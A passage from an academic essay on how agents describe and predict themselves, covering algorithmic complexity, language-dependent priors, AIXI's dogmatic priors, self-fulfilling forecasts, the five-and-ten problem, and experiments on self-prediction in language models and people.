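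This removes the reward for inactivity, but it also gives up the idea that an agent should be easy to describe. For a fixed history, the total reward is the number of bits the agent's first compressor needed minus the number its latest one needs. Ruth earns 792 whether she goes from a plain list of 1,000 bits to 241 and then to 208, earning 759 and then 33, or finds the better rule at once. Either way, she can't earn much more than 1,000 minus the complexity of her log. To keep earning, she has to do something new that she can't yet compress, such as trying to juggle for the first time. Her settled habits earn her the least. If she ran out of learnable patterns, activity and inactivity would earn the same.

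Compression progress is not always worthwhile. The digits of π look random until an agent finds a short program that prints them, and finding it saves many bits even if nobody needs the digits. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Rayhawk with the point that some things that are interesting by Schmidhuber's definition do not interest people. An agent could also fill its log with an elaborate pattern so that it can discover the pattern later. Schmidhuber assumes that better explanations of the past help an agent pursue its other goals, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm the agent.

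The agent also has to guess where it can still make progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study whether past progress is a sign of more to come. A position-paper version of the work, *Position* (2026), concludes that it can be in theory, but that this depends heavily on one's assumptions. Compression progress is therefore a promising reward for exploration, but it doesn't give an agent a good reason to make itself simple.

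### Opponents and partners

In matching pennies, Ruth and an opponent each choose heads or tails in secret. The opponent wins 1 from her if the choices match, and she wins 1 from him if they differ. Suppose she plays heads 70 per cent of the time and the opponent knows it. He always plays heads and wins 70 per cent of the rounds, so she loses an average of 0.4 a round. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin instead, she breaks even on average, whatever he does.

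Being predictable to a partner has the opposite effect. Suppose Ruth and a friend each choose one of two cafés without talking, and each gains 1 if they meet and loses 1 if they don't. "Heads" now means the café by the station. If the friend knows Ruth's habits, Ruth's results are the reverse of those in the first game.

| Ruth's habit | Bits per round in a long log | Against an opponent who knows it | With a partner who knows it |
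|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | about 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Heads and tails in turn | about 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Heads 70% of the time, at random | 0.88 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No general preference for compressible behaviour can be right both with partners and against opponents. The 70 per cent habit saves Ruth 0.12 bits a round, but against an opponent it loses her 0.4 points a round. If she had to use one habit with everybody and the stakes were always equal, she should be predictable only if more than half of her encounters were with partners.

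If Ruth tosses a fair coin, nobody can compress the log of her choices, but her policy, "toss a coin", is very short. She can also easily explain why she plays this way, since any pattern would help her opponent. Velleman's standard therefore permits random play, and only a reward for compressible actions, like the one in LZ-SAC, would penalise it. She can also combine the two habits by choosing heads with friends and tossing a coin with opponents, which adds one clause to her rule. If half the people she meets are friends and she tells friends from opponents correctly 90 per cent of the time, she averages 0.9 with friends and −0.1 with opponents, or 0.4 overall. She would average zero if she used either habit with everybody.

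Premakumar and colleagues think that partners provide the main benefit of self-modelling. They compare agents to lions that hunt together, where one starts the chase, others steer the prey, and another waits in ambush. Each has to anticipate the rest, so an agent that has simplified itself for its own self-model should also be a better partner. They cite earlier work in which a model of its own attention helped an agent somewhat on solitary tasks and much more on cooperative ones. But their own experiments involved no partners, so the link from simpler weights to better cooperation remains untested. (Agents that are already alike may not need it, since each can use itself as a model of the other.)

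In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman connects self-understanding to morality. He argues that people understand themselves more easily within a shared way of life, so the aim of self-understanding favours ways of life marked by universality, transparency and mutuality. This is plausible where people already want to cooperate, but transparency alone does not make an agent worth cooperating with. If others can see that an agent will always defect, they will learn to avoid it.

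## Limits set by computation and by the choice of language

Ease of description helps Ruth coordinate with a friend only if both find the same things easy to describe. The lengths in the earlier examples, such as 40 bits for one rule and 120 for another, depend on the language used to describe the rules. In a different language, the second rule might have had the shorter description.

### The invariance theorem

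Algorithmic information theorists usually answer this worry with the invariance theorem. For any two universal programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof is that any program in B can run in A with an interpreter for B in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever the program is, so the shortest description in A exceeds the shortest in B by at most that length. The same holds in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

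If c is 1,000 bits and the string takes a million bits to describe, the choice of language hardly matters. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the order matters: if someone fixes two languages first and then studies a longer and longer string, the complexities per symbol converge, but if the string comes first, its complexities in two languages chosen afterwards can differ by any amount. For example, someone who already has Ruth's log can design a language in which a one-bit instruction prints it. The theorem is also little help with short descriptions. Most things a person might want take only a few words to state, and c may be larger than the length of any of those descriptions.

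### Helping friends or getting money

Suppose there are two hypotheses about what Ruth wants, and two languages in which to state them.

| | "Help friends" | "Get money" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 10 bits | 30 bits | 2^20 to 1 for friends |
| Language B | 60 bits | 15 bits | 2^45 to 1 for money |

Someone who uses A starts with odds of about a million to one in favour of friends, and someone who uses B starts with odds of about 35 trillion to one in favour of money. The invariance theorem allows this as long as an interpreter for A takes at least 50 bits in B and an interpreter for B takes at least 15 bits in A. In general, changing the language can shift the odds between two hypotheses by at most the combined length of the two interpreters, which here must be at least 65 bits. Interpreters for ordinary programming languages usually take thousands of bits, so the theorem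 allows much larger reversals than this one.

Evidence can overturn either prior. Suppose Ruth sometimes chooses between helping a friend move house and doing paid overtime, and each hypothesis gives a 90 per cent probability to the option it favours. Each choice then changes the odds by a factor of nine, or about 3.2 bits. If Ruth does the overtime seven times in a row, the person who uses A will come to think that she wants money. The person who uses B will change his mind only after she helps her friends 15 times in a row.

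But many choices don't favour either hypothesis. If Ruth helps a friend who always pays her well, both hypotheses predict this equally well, so the odds stay the same, even after 10,000 such favours. To learn which hypothesis is true, Ruth has to find situations in which their predictions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann's decompositions predict the same action in every situation, so the language would always determine the odds between them.

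Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that priors from different languages eventually agree. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) sets out their argument. Any two Solomonoff priors give non-zero probability to the same events, so by a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins (1962) their predictions almost surely converge as data come in. However, the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. Neth contrasts "natural" languages with "gruesome" ones, in which ten zeros followed by ones are simpler than zeros throughout. The idea comes from Nelson Goodman, who asked why we expect emeralds to stay green. However many dry mornings Ruth has cycled, there is a universal language in which the simplest hypothesis is that she will start taking the bus tomorrow. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Even when the predictions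 converge, two people could agree about everything Ruth will do and still disagree about why.

### Languages that lock an agent into a policy

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can keep it from ever getting the evidence that would correct it. A weather predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the weather whatever it predicted. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how serious this problem can be for AIXI, the ideal agent that plans with a Solomonoff prior.

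For any policy that a program can carry out, one can define a hostile environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. One can then construct a universal prior in which this environment outweighs the ordinary mixture of environments by a ratio of 1 to ε, where ε is any small positive number.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy is "always take the bus", and ε is 0.1. Ruth then gives the hostile environment a probability of about 91 per cent. The bus is worth 0.3 to her and cycling would be worth 0.9, but she expects only about 0.08 from cycling because she thinks it will probably ruin everything afterwards, so she takes the bus. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about bus journeys, so the 91 per cent never changes. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, and prove that it makes AIXI follow the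 chosen policy for as long as the expected reward from that policy stays above ε. In a task that rewards correct predictions, such an agent could keep getting only one symbol in three right, when tossing a coin would get half right.

Ruth's self-model could be excellent throughout, since "I always take the bus" is short and correct every morning. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy accurately but may never learn the value of the actions it avoids. An agent's success in predicting itself is therefore not evidence that its prior is harmless.

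They also construct an indifference prior for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. In the language that defines this prior, every program begins with m random bits, which determine whether the machine reverses each of the agent's actions before responding to it. Since all patterns of reversal are equally likely, every policy has the same expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a version of AIXI with limited computing time from acting at all.

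An agent can escape the dogmatic prior by exploring. If Ruth cycled once and enjoyed it, she would refute the hostile hypothesis, but she puts the risk of losing everything at 91 per cent. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that explores enough for its average performance to approach the best possible in any computable environment. They warn that it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by walking into a trap, because even the best policy earns very little from there.

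### What Solomonoff's bound rewards

The usual argument for a simplicity prior is Solomonoff's bound, which limits the total error of a predictor that gives the true source some weight. Sterkenburg objects that simplicity does no work in the proof. The proof uses only the weight w(i) that a mixture gives to hypothesis i. The mixture's total loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most

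−log₂ w(i).

The bound on the extra loss holds for any choice of weights. If we swap the weights of a 10-bit program and a 1,000-bit program in a Solomonoff prior, the bound falls from 1,000 bits to 10 if the long program is the true account of Ruth, and rises from 10 bits to 1,000 if the short one is. The bound does not show which prior is better, because that depends on which program is true, or at least more likely to be true.

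Sterkenburg strengthens the objection with a theorem that two constructions give the same class of Solomonoff priors. One feeds random bits to a universal machine, which makes short programs likely, and the other mixes all the hypotheses with any weights that a program can compute. Only the first makes the priors look like a formal version of Occam's razor. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), his earlier work argued that such defences of the razor reduce to the assumption that the data have a computable source.

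One reply is that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. There are infinitely many hypotheses and their weights cannot add up to more than one, so only finitely many can have a weight above any given threshold. Very long hypotheses must then have very small weights in any prior. This is correct, but it allows any ranking of the first billion hypotheses, which probably include every account of herself that Ruth would seriously consider.

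Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, offer a more practical defence. Two commuters, Lisa and Sally, check whether a bus runs in six consecutive half-days and observe 010101, where 1 means that it runs. Sally chooses the simplest theory and expects the alternation to continue. Lisa cares only about fit, and chooses the theory that the sequence lists the binary digits of 43/128, which also fits perfectly but predicts that 100000 comes next. An agent like Lisa can keep choosing theories that fit the past and never settle on the true one. An agent who works through the theories in a fixed order rejects false ones until she reaches the true one, provided that it is on her list and the sequence is not one that exploits her method.

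Gilboa and Samuelson conclude that evidence alone is not enough for learning, and that a learner also needs some way to rank theories. They say this ranking could come from plausibility, aesthetic taste or social norms as well as from simplicity. Their result gives Ruth a good reason to rank accounts of herself before looking at her log, but it does not show that she should rank them by length.

### Whether a shared language helps

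*Realism about the external world* (2026) instead replies that a theory built on algorithmic probability predicts only what holds for every choice of universal machine. Such a theory avoids arbitrary results by making no predictions about short descriptions, so it would not determine whether Ruth wants to help her friends or get money.

Others try to exclude the gruesome languages. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone accepts. If the two interpreters in the example took fewer than 20 bits together, no change of language could reverse the million-to-one odds in favour of friends. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Their results also show that short interpreters are not enough. With ε at 0.1, an interpreter for the ordinary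 language takes about four bits in the dogmatic one. The length of the reverse interpreter depends partly on the length of the policy's description, and "always take the bus" is very short. A limit on interpreter length would therefore exclude elaborate dogmas more easily than simple ones.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to remove the dependence on a reference machine by weighting each universal computer by how often it would come up if computers emulated one another at random. Computers that are hard to emulate would come up rarely and get a low probability. He proved that these frequencies do not settle down on the set of all computers, so they cannot provide a natural weighting. He also argued that other attempts to remove the dependence must fail, though restricting the set of computers can help in some situations.

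*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) notes that a Bayesian can interpret the machine as the observer's existing knowledge, but still calls the choice of machine arbitrary. It proposes using the universe itself as an objective choice. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. Solomonoff preferred to keep the dependence on the observer. He found a machine that he considered objective but rejected it because it contained no prior information.

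Solomonoff's view suggests the best argument for a shared language. People have spent a long time describing one another, and an efficient code for their motives would give each motive a length equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of its frequency. If wanting to help friends best explains the behaviour of one person in four, and wanting money one in eight, the lengths are 2 and 3 bits, so the prior odds are only two to one. Language B would describe such a population very inefficiently. A shared language also exists before Ruth looks at her own record, so she cannot choose it to get an answer she likes.

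However, this justifies relying on brevity only as evidence of how common each motive is, and someone who knew the frequencies could use them directly. Languages also tend to have short words for the motives people mention often, which may not be the ones they often have. A motive that people like to claim may have a shorter name than one they usually hide. A language that suits human motives may also be a poor fit for a very different kind of agent.

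### Finding and proving the shortest description

Even when everyone agrees on a language, no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program, of perhaps 10,100 bits, could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. But no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the 10,000-bit program cannot exist.

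Ruth has no general way to confirm that her 208-bit description is the shortest. She would have to know what every shorter program prints, but some programs run for ever, and no general method can determine which ones will stop. She can run them all for a fixed time and keep the shortest description she finds. A longer search may lower her estimate, but she cannot in general tell when it has reached the true value.

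Chaitin proved in the early 1970s that mathematical argument does not get around this problem. For any system of axioms that proves only truths and whose proofs a program can check, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L, although all but finitely many strings do. If it could, a program could search through the proofs until it found such a proof, then print the string in question. The program would need only the axioms, L and some fixed instructions, which for a large enough L take fewer than L bits. The string's complexity would then be less than L, so the system would have proved something false.

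If the axioms and instructions take 5,000 bits, L needs to be only slightly larger. An agent that reasons from those axioms can never prove that a 6,000-bit description of itself is the shortest, even if it is. It can still prove that a description is not the shortest by finding a shorter one. Stronger axioms raise L but do not remove the limit. The problem does not affect Ruth's choice of the 120-bit rule, because she only had to show that it gave the smallest total among three candidates. That is a much weaker claim than that no program could do better.

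### Complete self-description and the contrary agent

An agent's program can contain a complete description of its own source code without needing an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. For example, a program can consist of an instruction followed by a quoted copy of that instruction. If the instruction is to print the quoted text once without quotation marks and once with them, the program prints itself in full. An instruction of 10,000 bits gives a program of about 20,000 bits, but the program's complexity is hardly greater than the instruction's, since the second half copies the first. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem extends this to programs for any task, so a program can obtain its own source code and then search it for faults or run it.

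An agent's source code does not include the current contents of its memory, which the agent might also want to know. The agent can save a snapshot of its memory and examine it, but by then the snapshot describes a past state.

Even someone who knows an agent completely may be unable to tell it correctly what it will do. Suppose Ruth, like the contrary commuter, does the opposite of any forecast she hears. No definite forecast can be correct once she has heard it, although the forecaster could leave a correct one unseen in a sealed envelope. The same problem arises if Ruth makes the forecast herself. If her program calculates what she will do and then reverses the answer, the calculation either gives the wrong result or never finishes. Reflective oracles, which Meulemans and colleagues use to secure a grain of truth, avoid the contradiction by answering at random in such cases.

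The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this idea in 1963 to show that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, a program can run the predictor and always choose a symbol to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never does better than guessing. An agent can defeat a predictor without intending to. For example, someone who takes the bus every day of her life defeats a predictor that always gives 50 per cent. Neth notes that, for this predictor, Putnam's construction can produce a sequence of nothing but zeros.

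### Run time and speed-weighted priors

A short self-description can also be too slow to use. Suppose an agent takes T steps to reach a decision, and those steps include simulating its whole deliberation step by step. The simulation would take at least T steps, and the agent would need more steps to start it and read the result, so T would have to be greater than itself. The agent must therefore either stop the simulation early or never act. Some agents can be predicted by a shortcut. If Ruth spends ten minutes at the window every morning and always follows the weather, a one-line rule predicts her choice immediately. But some programs produce results that no other program can obtain much faster, and an agent of this kind can learn exactly what it will do only by doing about as much work as deciding takes.

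A prior based only on description length doesn't account for the time needed to compute a prediction. For an agent with access to its own code, "run my program" is an exact description of its policy that takes only a few bits. It is probably the shortest description available, but running the program usually takes too long to give a useful forecast.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, presents the Speed Prior, which also penalises run time. He defines it by a procedure that guesses programs by tossing a coin. Each bit of the program takes one toss and halves the time allowed for running it, and each doubling of the time takes another successful toss. A program of n bits that needs T steps therefore gets a weight of roughly

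2^(−2n) / T.

Suppose the simulation "run my program" takes 20 bits and 2^60 steps, while a rule that fits the agent's record equally well takes 35 bits and 2^10 steps. The Solomonoff prior favours the simulation by 2^15 to 1. The Speed Prior gives the simulation a weight of 2^(−100) and the rule a weight of 2^(−80), so it favours the rule by about a million to one. Gilboa and Samuelson also combine program length with computational difficulty in the version of their result for agents that are themselves programs.

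The Speed Prior also makes predictions computable. The total weight of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t, so a predictor can stop after a finite time and know roughly the most weight it could have left out. Under the Solomonoff prior, a short program that has run for a billion years might still produce Ruth's log and change the forecast.

Schmidhuber justifies the Speed Prior with the speculative assumption that a machine with limited resources computes the universe. A better justification for self-models is that Ruth decides within minutes, so she can rule out any account of her decision that needs more steps than her brain can perform in that time. But this supports only a cut-off, and the Speed Prior also penalises slow programs that finish well within the limit. If careful deliberation takes 2^40 steps and a habit of the same description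 length takes 2^10, the prior odds favour the habit by 2^30 to 1. An agent with this prior may therefore conclude too readily that it acts from habit.

The Speed Prior, like any computable prior, is open to Putnam's argument, because an agent with enough time to run the predictor and do the opposite will defeat it every time. Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff's method. They answer the problem of language by pointing out that different priors converge, and the problem of computability by recommending computable approximations, but these approximations need not converge. Each gives zero probability to some computable sequence, to which another approximation may give positive probability. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that, when two priors differ in this way, at least one of them gives positive probability to the two priors moving towards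 complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

Two people who use different languages and computable methods might therefore study Ruth's record forever and never agree about what she will do. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method for some choice of machine, so advice to approximate that method rules out almost nothing. He thinks it is more useful to ask which assumptions a method makes and where they are appropriate. In Ruth's case, that means asking why her language has a short phrase for one motive and a long one for another.

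## When a self-description changes or misreports behaviour

A badly chosen language can give Ruth a false account of herself, but it does not by itself change what she does. Believing the account may. Suppose she wakes up expecting to exercise that evening with probability p. During the day she gets round to each of three preparations with that same probability: packing her kit, booking a lane at the pool and turning down other invitations. She exercises if she has made at least two of them. If the three are independent, the probability that she exercises is

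3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the probability it produces, and here only 0, 0.5 and 1 are self-consistent. If Ruth starts at 0.6 and keeps revising her forecast to match the resulting probability, it rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. If she starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. Only 0 and 1 are stable, because the slope of the curve is zero there and small errors nearly disappear when she revises. At 0.5 the slope is 1.5, so a small error grows by half with each revision.

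Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it, as long as their reaction varies continuously with the forecast. The contrary commuter can't be given a definite prediction that comes true, because her reaction jumps. Their result does not limit how many forecasts can come true.

### Choosing between "never" and "always"

Suppose "never" and "always" each take 5 bits to state, and it takes another 10 bits to specify that there are no exceptions in 1,000 evenings. Either description then totals 15 bits, whereas a log produced by the forecast of one half takes about 1,000. Description length is therefore a reason to reject the coin-toss account, but not a reason to prefer "never" or "always" over the other. Ruth can't use her log to choose between them either, because she would exercise if she adopted "always" and not if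 she adopted "never", and the log would match whichever she adopted.

Ruth's past may determine which forecast she adopts without giving her a reason to adopt it. If she exercised on 40 per cent of evenings last year and expects the same this year, she will drift towards "never". Her preferences do give her a reason to adopt "always". If an evening's exercise is worth 2 points to her, "always" brings her 2 points an evening and "never" brings nothing. But this is a reason to want the belief, not evidence that it is true. Velleman argues that she has "epistemic freedom", since whichever forecast she adopts will come true. The philosopher Rae Langton objected that intentions would then be a kind of faith, because Ruth would have to believe first and get her evidence afterwards.

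Ruth can avoid the problem by changing the curve. If a friend books the lane every day, she needs only one of the other two preparations, and the probability that she exercises becomes 2p − p². The self-consistent forecasts are now 0 and 1, and 0 is no longer stable. Starting from 0.1, her forecast rises to 0.19, 0.34, 0.57, 0.81 and 0.97. But to know that this would work, she has to know how she would respond to forecasts she does not hold, and a log from years of forecasting "never" contains no evidence of that.

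Some evidence suggests that people's forecasts affect what they do. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity, and about 48 per cent predicted that they would. When later asked to collect, 31 per cent of those who had been asked to predict agreed, compared with 4 per cent of people who had made no prediction. The forecasts were far too high, but making them closed more than half of the gap between 4 and 48 per cent. The sample was small, and the effect is not reliable. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that asking people whether they would vote raised turnout, but a later replication by Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich found no such effect.

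*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post about large language models (LLMs), builds a theory of agency on self-confirming beliefs. It defines an action as a belief that is more likely to come true when the agent holds it, as when someone believes that she will pick up a glass of water and therefore does. A goal is an outcome that the agent expects and that depends on its actions. This theory doesn't need utility functions, but it counts missing exercise as Ruth's goal if she has settled on "never", however much she regrets it, because she expects to miss it and missing it depends on what she believes she will do. The definition also leaves out aims that an agent thinks unlikely, such as winning an Olympic medal. The post suggests treating these as beliefs held so firmly that the agent's other beliefs must adjust to them.

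### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers deny that a person can assign a probability to an act while she is deciding whether to do it. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration, and Isaac Levi defended the same view with the phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction". One of their arguments relies on the link between probabilities and bets. Suppose cycling is worth 2 points to Ruth this morning and the bus is worth 1, so she is nearly certain to cycle. If she is offered a ticket that pays 3 points if she takes the bus, she should be willing to pay up to 2 points for it, because she can then take the bus and end up with more than cycling would give her. Paying 2 points for a prize of 3 would normally indicate a probability of two thirds, but here the price only reflects how much she prefers cycling.

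Levi and Spohn also thought such a probability would be useless. Once Ruth knows what each journey is worth, she can choose the better one without asking how likely she is to choose it. Levi added that if she is certain she will choose rationally and knows which option is best, she has already ruled out the others and has nothing left to decide.

Wlodek Rabinowicz and James Joyce replied in separate papers in 2002, and Alan Hájek in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). The betting argument is the easiest to answer. The ticket changes what Ruth has reason to do, so it is a poor measure of what she believed before the offer, but she may still have believed something. A forecast that is useless for one decision can also be useful for another, such as whether to tell a colleague when she will arrive. And if Ruth has no probability for cycling, it is hard to see how she could have one for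 arriving wet. Joyce also argued that a deliberating agent's beliefs about her own acts can go beyond her earlier evidence, because holding them helps to make them true.

Levi's point about certainty is stronger, since someone who regards an option as impossible can hardly deliberate about it. But it rules out only extreme probabilities, and only for the choice at hand. Ruth makes her forecast about exercise in the morning and decides in the evening, so even Levi could accept it, along with her forecasts about the locker and the swimming pool.

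### The five-and-ten problem

Certainty about its own choice causes more trouble for an agent that reasons by proof. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a program that can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. The program has access to its own source code, searches for proofs about what it will get from each choice, and takes the note with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it proves that it will get five dollars if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. It then takes the five.

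The proof can be correct. In formal logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a statement that begins "if the program takes the ten" is true because the program does not take it. The same statement is false as a claim about what would have happened if the program had taken the ten.

Löb's theorem shows that the program may find such a proof. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. By examining its own code, the program can show that a proof of the statement about the two notes would lead it to take the five, which would make the statement true. The statement is therefore provable, and the program takes the five if its search reaches that proof first. "I take the five" is then a short and accurate self-description, but the program gets five dollars less than if it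 had taken the ten.

Using probabilities does not remove the difficulty. Calculating the expected payoff from the ten, given that the program takes it, requires dividing by the probability that it does. If that probability is zero, the result is undefined, and the program can assign any value to the ten without contradicting its other beliefs.

One remedy is to add a rule that if the program ever proves it will not take a note, it immediately takes that note. If its axioms prove only truths, it will never find such a proof, because the rule would make the conclusion false. This keeps both options open, much as Levi thought deliberation requires. Another remedy is to have the program occasionally act at random, so that every option has some probability. But random acts can be misleading. If Ruth tossed a coin at the pool door to decide whether to swim, she would sometimes have to swim without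 her kit, which would be a poor test of whether she enjoys swimming.

### Predictor-policy incoherence

An agent can make a milder version of this mistake by underestimating how well it will act later. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in predictive models that people turn into agents. Such a model learns to predict the actions of the agents in its training data. To make it act, people tell it that the episode ends in success and have it carry out the action it predicts.

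Their example is a game with three rounds. In each round, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. The best first move is therefore a diamond. But suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. One player in eight plays three diamonds and wins, while one in four starts with a heart and wins. Among the winners, hearts outnumber diamonds two to one as first moves, so the model starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does start with a diamond, it always wins, because it follows with two more diamonds, the only winning continuation.

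Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its first move as though a random player would make the next two. Similarly, Ruth turned down a locker because she underestimated how often she would cycle. They measure the incoherence by how much the model's choices change when conditioned on success, summed over all the situations in the game. Training a larger model on more games between random players would not reduce the incoherence, because the model already predicts those players perfectly.

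Retraining the model on its own successful games helps. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any game with finitely many states, actions and steps, repeated retraining makes the policy optimal in the limit and removes the incoherence, provided every action has a nonzero probability at the start. A self-description can violate this condition. If Ruth is certain she never exercises, and acts accordingly, she will have no successful evenings to learn from.

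They also trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, conditioned it on winning, and retrained it twice on games it had played against a random opponent. Its average score (1 for a win, a half for a draw) rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. The measured incoherence fell and then rose again, so the experiment does not show that greater coherence caused the better scores. The rise is consistent with the theorem, under which incoherence has to vanish only in the limit.

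Retraining can also correct false beliefs about the world. In another game, experts opened a padlock whose code they knew, and a model trained to imitate them treated its own guesses as evidence that they were right. Retraining reduced the measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model opened the lock hardly more often than before.

Later work with language models used the feedback without the reward. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models to predict their own tendency to answer yes to various kinds of question. Training changed the models' behaviour as well as their predictions, as it had in the networks that became simpler by predicting themselves. The first three columns of figures below show correlations between predictions and behaviour.

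| Model | Untrained model, own behaviour | Trained model, its new behaviour | Trained model, its old behaviour | Shift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem because the training data describe a model that the training then alters. They write that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. Going by the figures, this description fits Qwen better, since Llama's predictions match its new behaviour more closely than its old. Nothing in this training favours good behaviour over bad, so even if further rounds made a model's predictions match its behaviour, that behaviour might still be bad.

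### What people know about their own reasons

A self-description can also be wrong without changing behaviour. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

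Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a general theory of why anyone would make them. In a related study, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows varied the description of a job applicant and asked participants how each detail had affected their judgements of her. Their answers closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard about the details, but matched the actual effects only for judgements of her intelligence. The shoppers could have said "I took the one on the right" as briefly as "the knit was finer", but most people would not list position as a reason for liking stockings.

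Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the test was unfair because the effect of position appears only when one compares many shoppers, and each shopper saw only her own choice. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately what they are attending to while they perform a task, but do worse when they have to explain it afterwards. These replies limit the conclusion, but the shoppers' explanations were still wrong.

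Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations of their individual choices in an experiment published in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of those trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the switches at once, and no more than 26 per cent when later reports of suspicion were included. Many gave reasons that could not have produced their choice, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. They and their colleagues also switched jams and teas at a market stall after shoppers had picked a favourite, and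 shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

A false account can then change later choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had accepted a switched photograph were more likely to prefer that face when they chose again. The psychologist Nick Chater, who took part in that study, argues in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) that people have no store of hidden preferences to report. He thinks they make up a preference when asked, drawing on memories of what they said and did before, and that following these precedents keeps them consistent. If he is right, Ruth's self-model gives her precedents for making up her next preferences rather than a description of wants she already had.

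The experiments support a weaker claim, because someone who overlooks a switched photograph may have slightly preferred one face and then forgotten which. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with an interviewer who guided some participants through a careful description of their choice, and these participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. In Argentina, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions. Many people defended the altered answers, but they were less confident in them than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. Their voting intentions did not change, unlike those in an earlier Swedish study. People therefore seem to keep some trace of what they chose. If that trace lasts and guides many later choices, it does most of what people expect of a preference, even though Chater could call it a precedent.

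People also make flattering forecasts of their own behaviour. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students about an upcoming charity flower sale. Of the students, 83 per cent predicted that they would buy a flower, and on average they expected 56 per cent of their fellow students to. When the sale took place, 43 per cent bought one, so the students' predictions about others were closer to how they themselves behaved than their predictions about themselves.

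### Language models and outside observers

Language models produce fluent descriptions of themselves, and researchers can check these against behaviour on a scale that is impossible with people. The usual test is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a different model with the same evidence, as it should if it has access to facts about itself that others lack.

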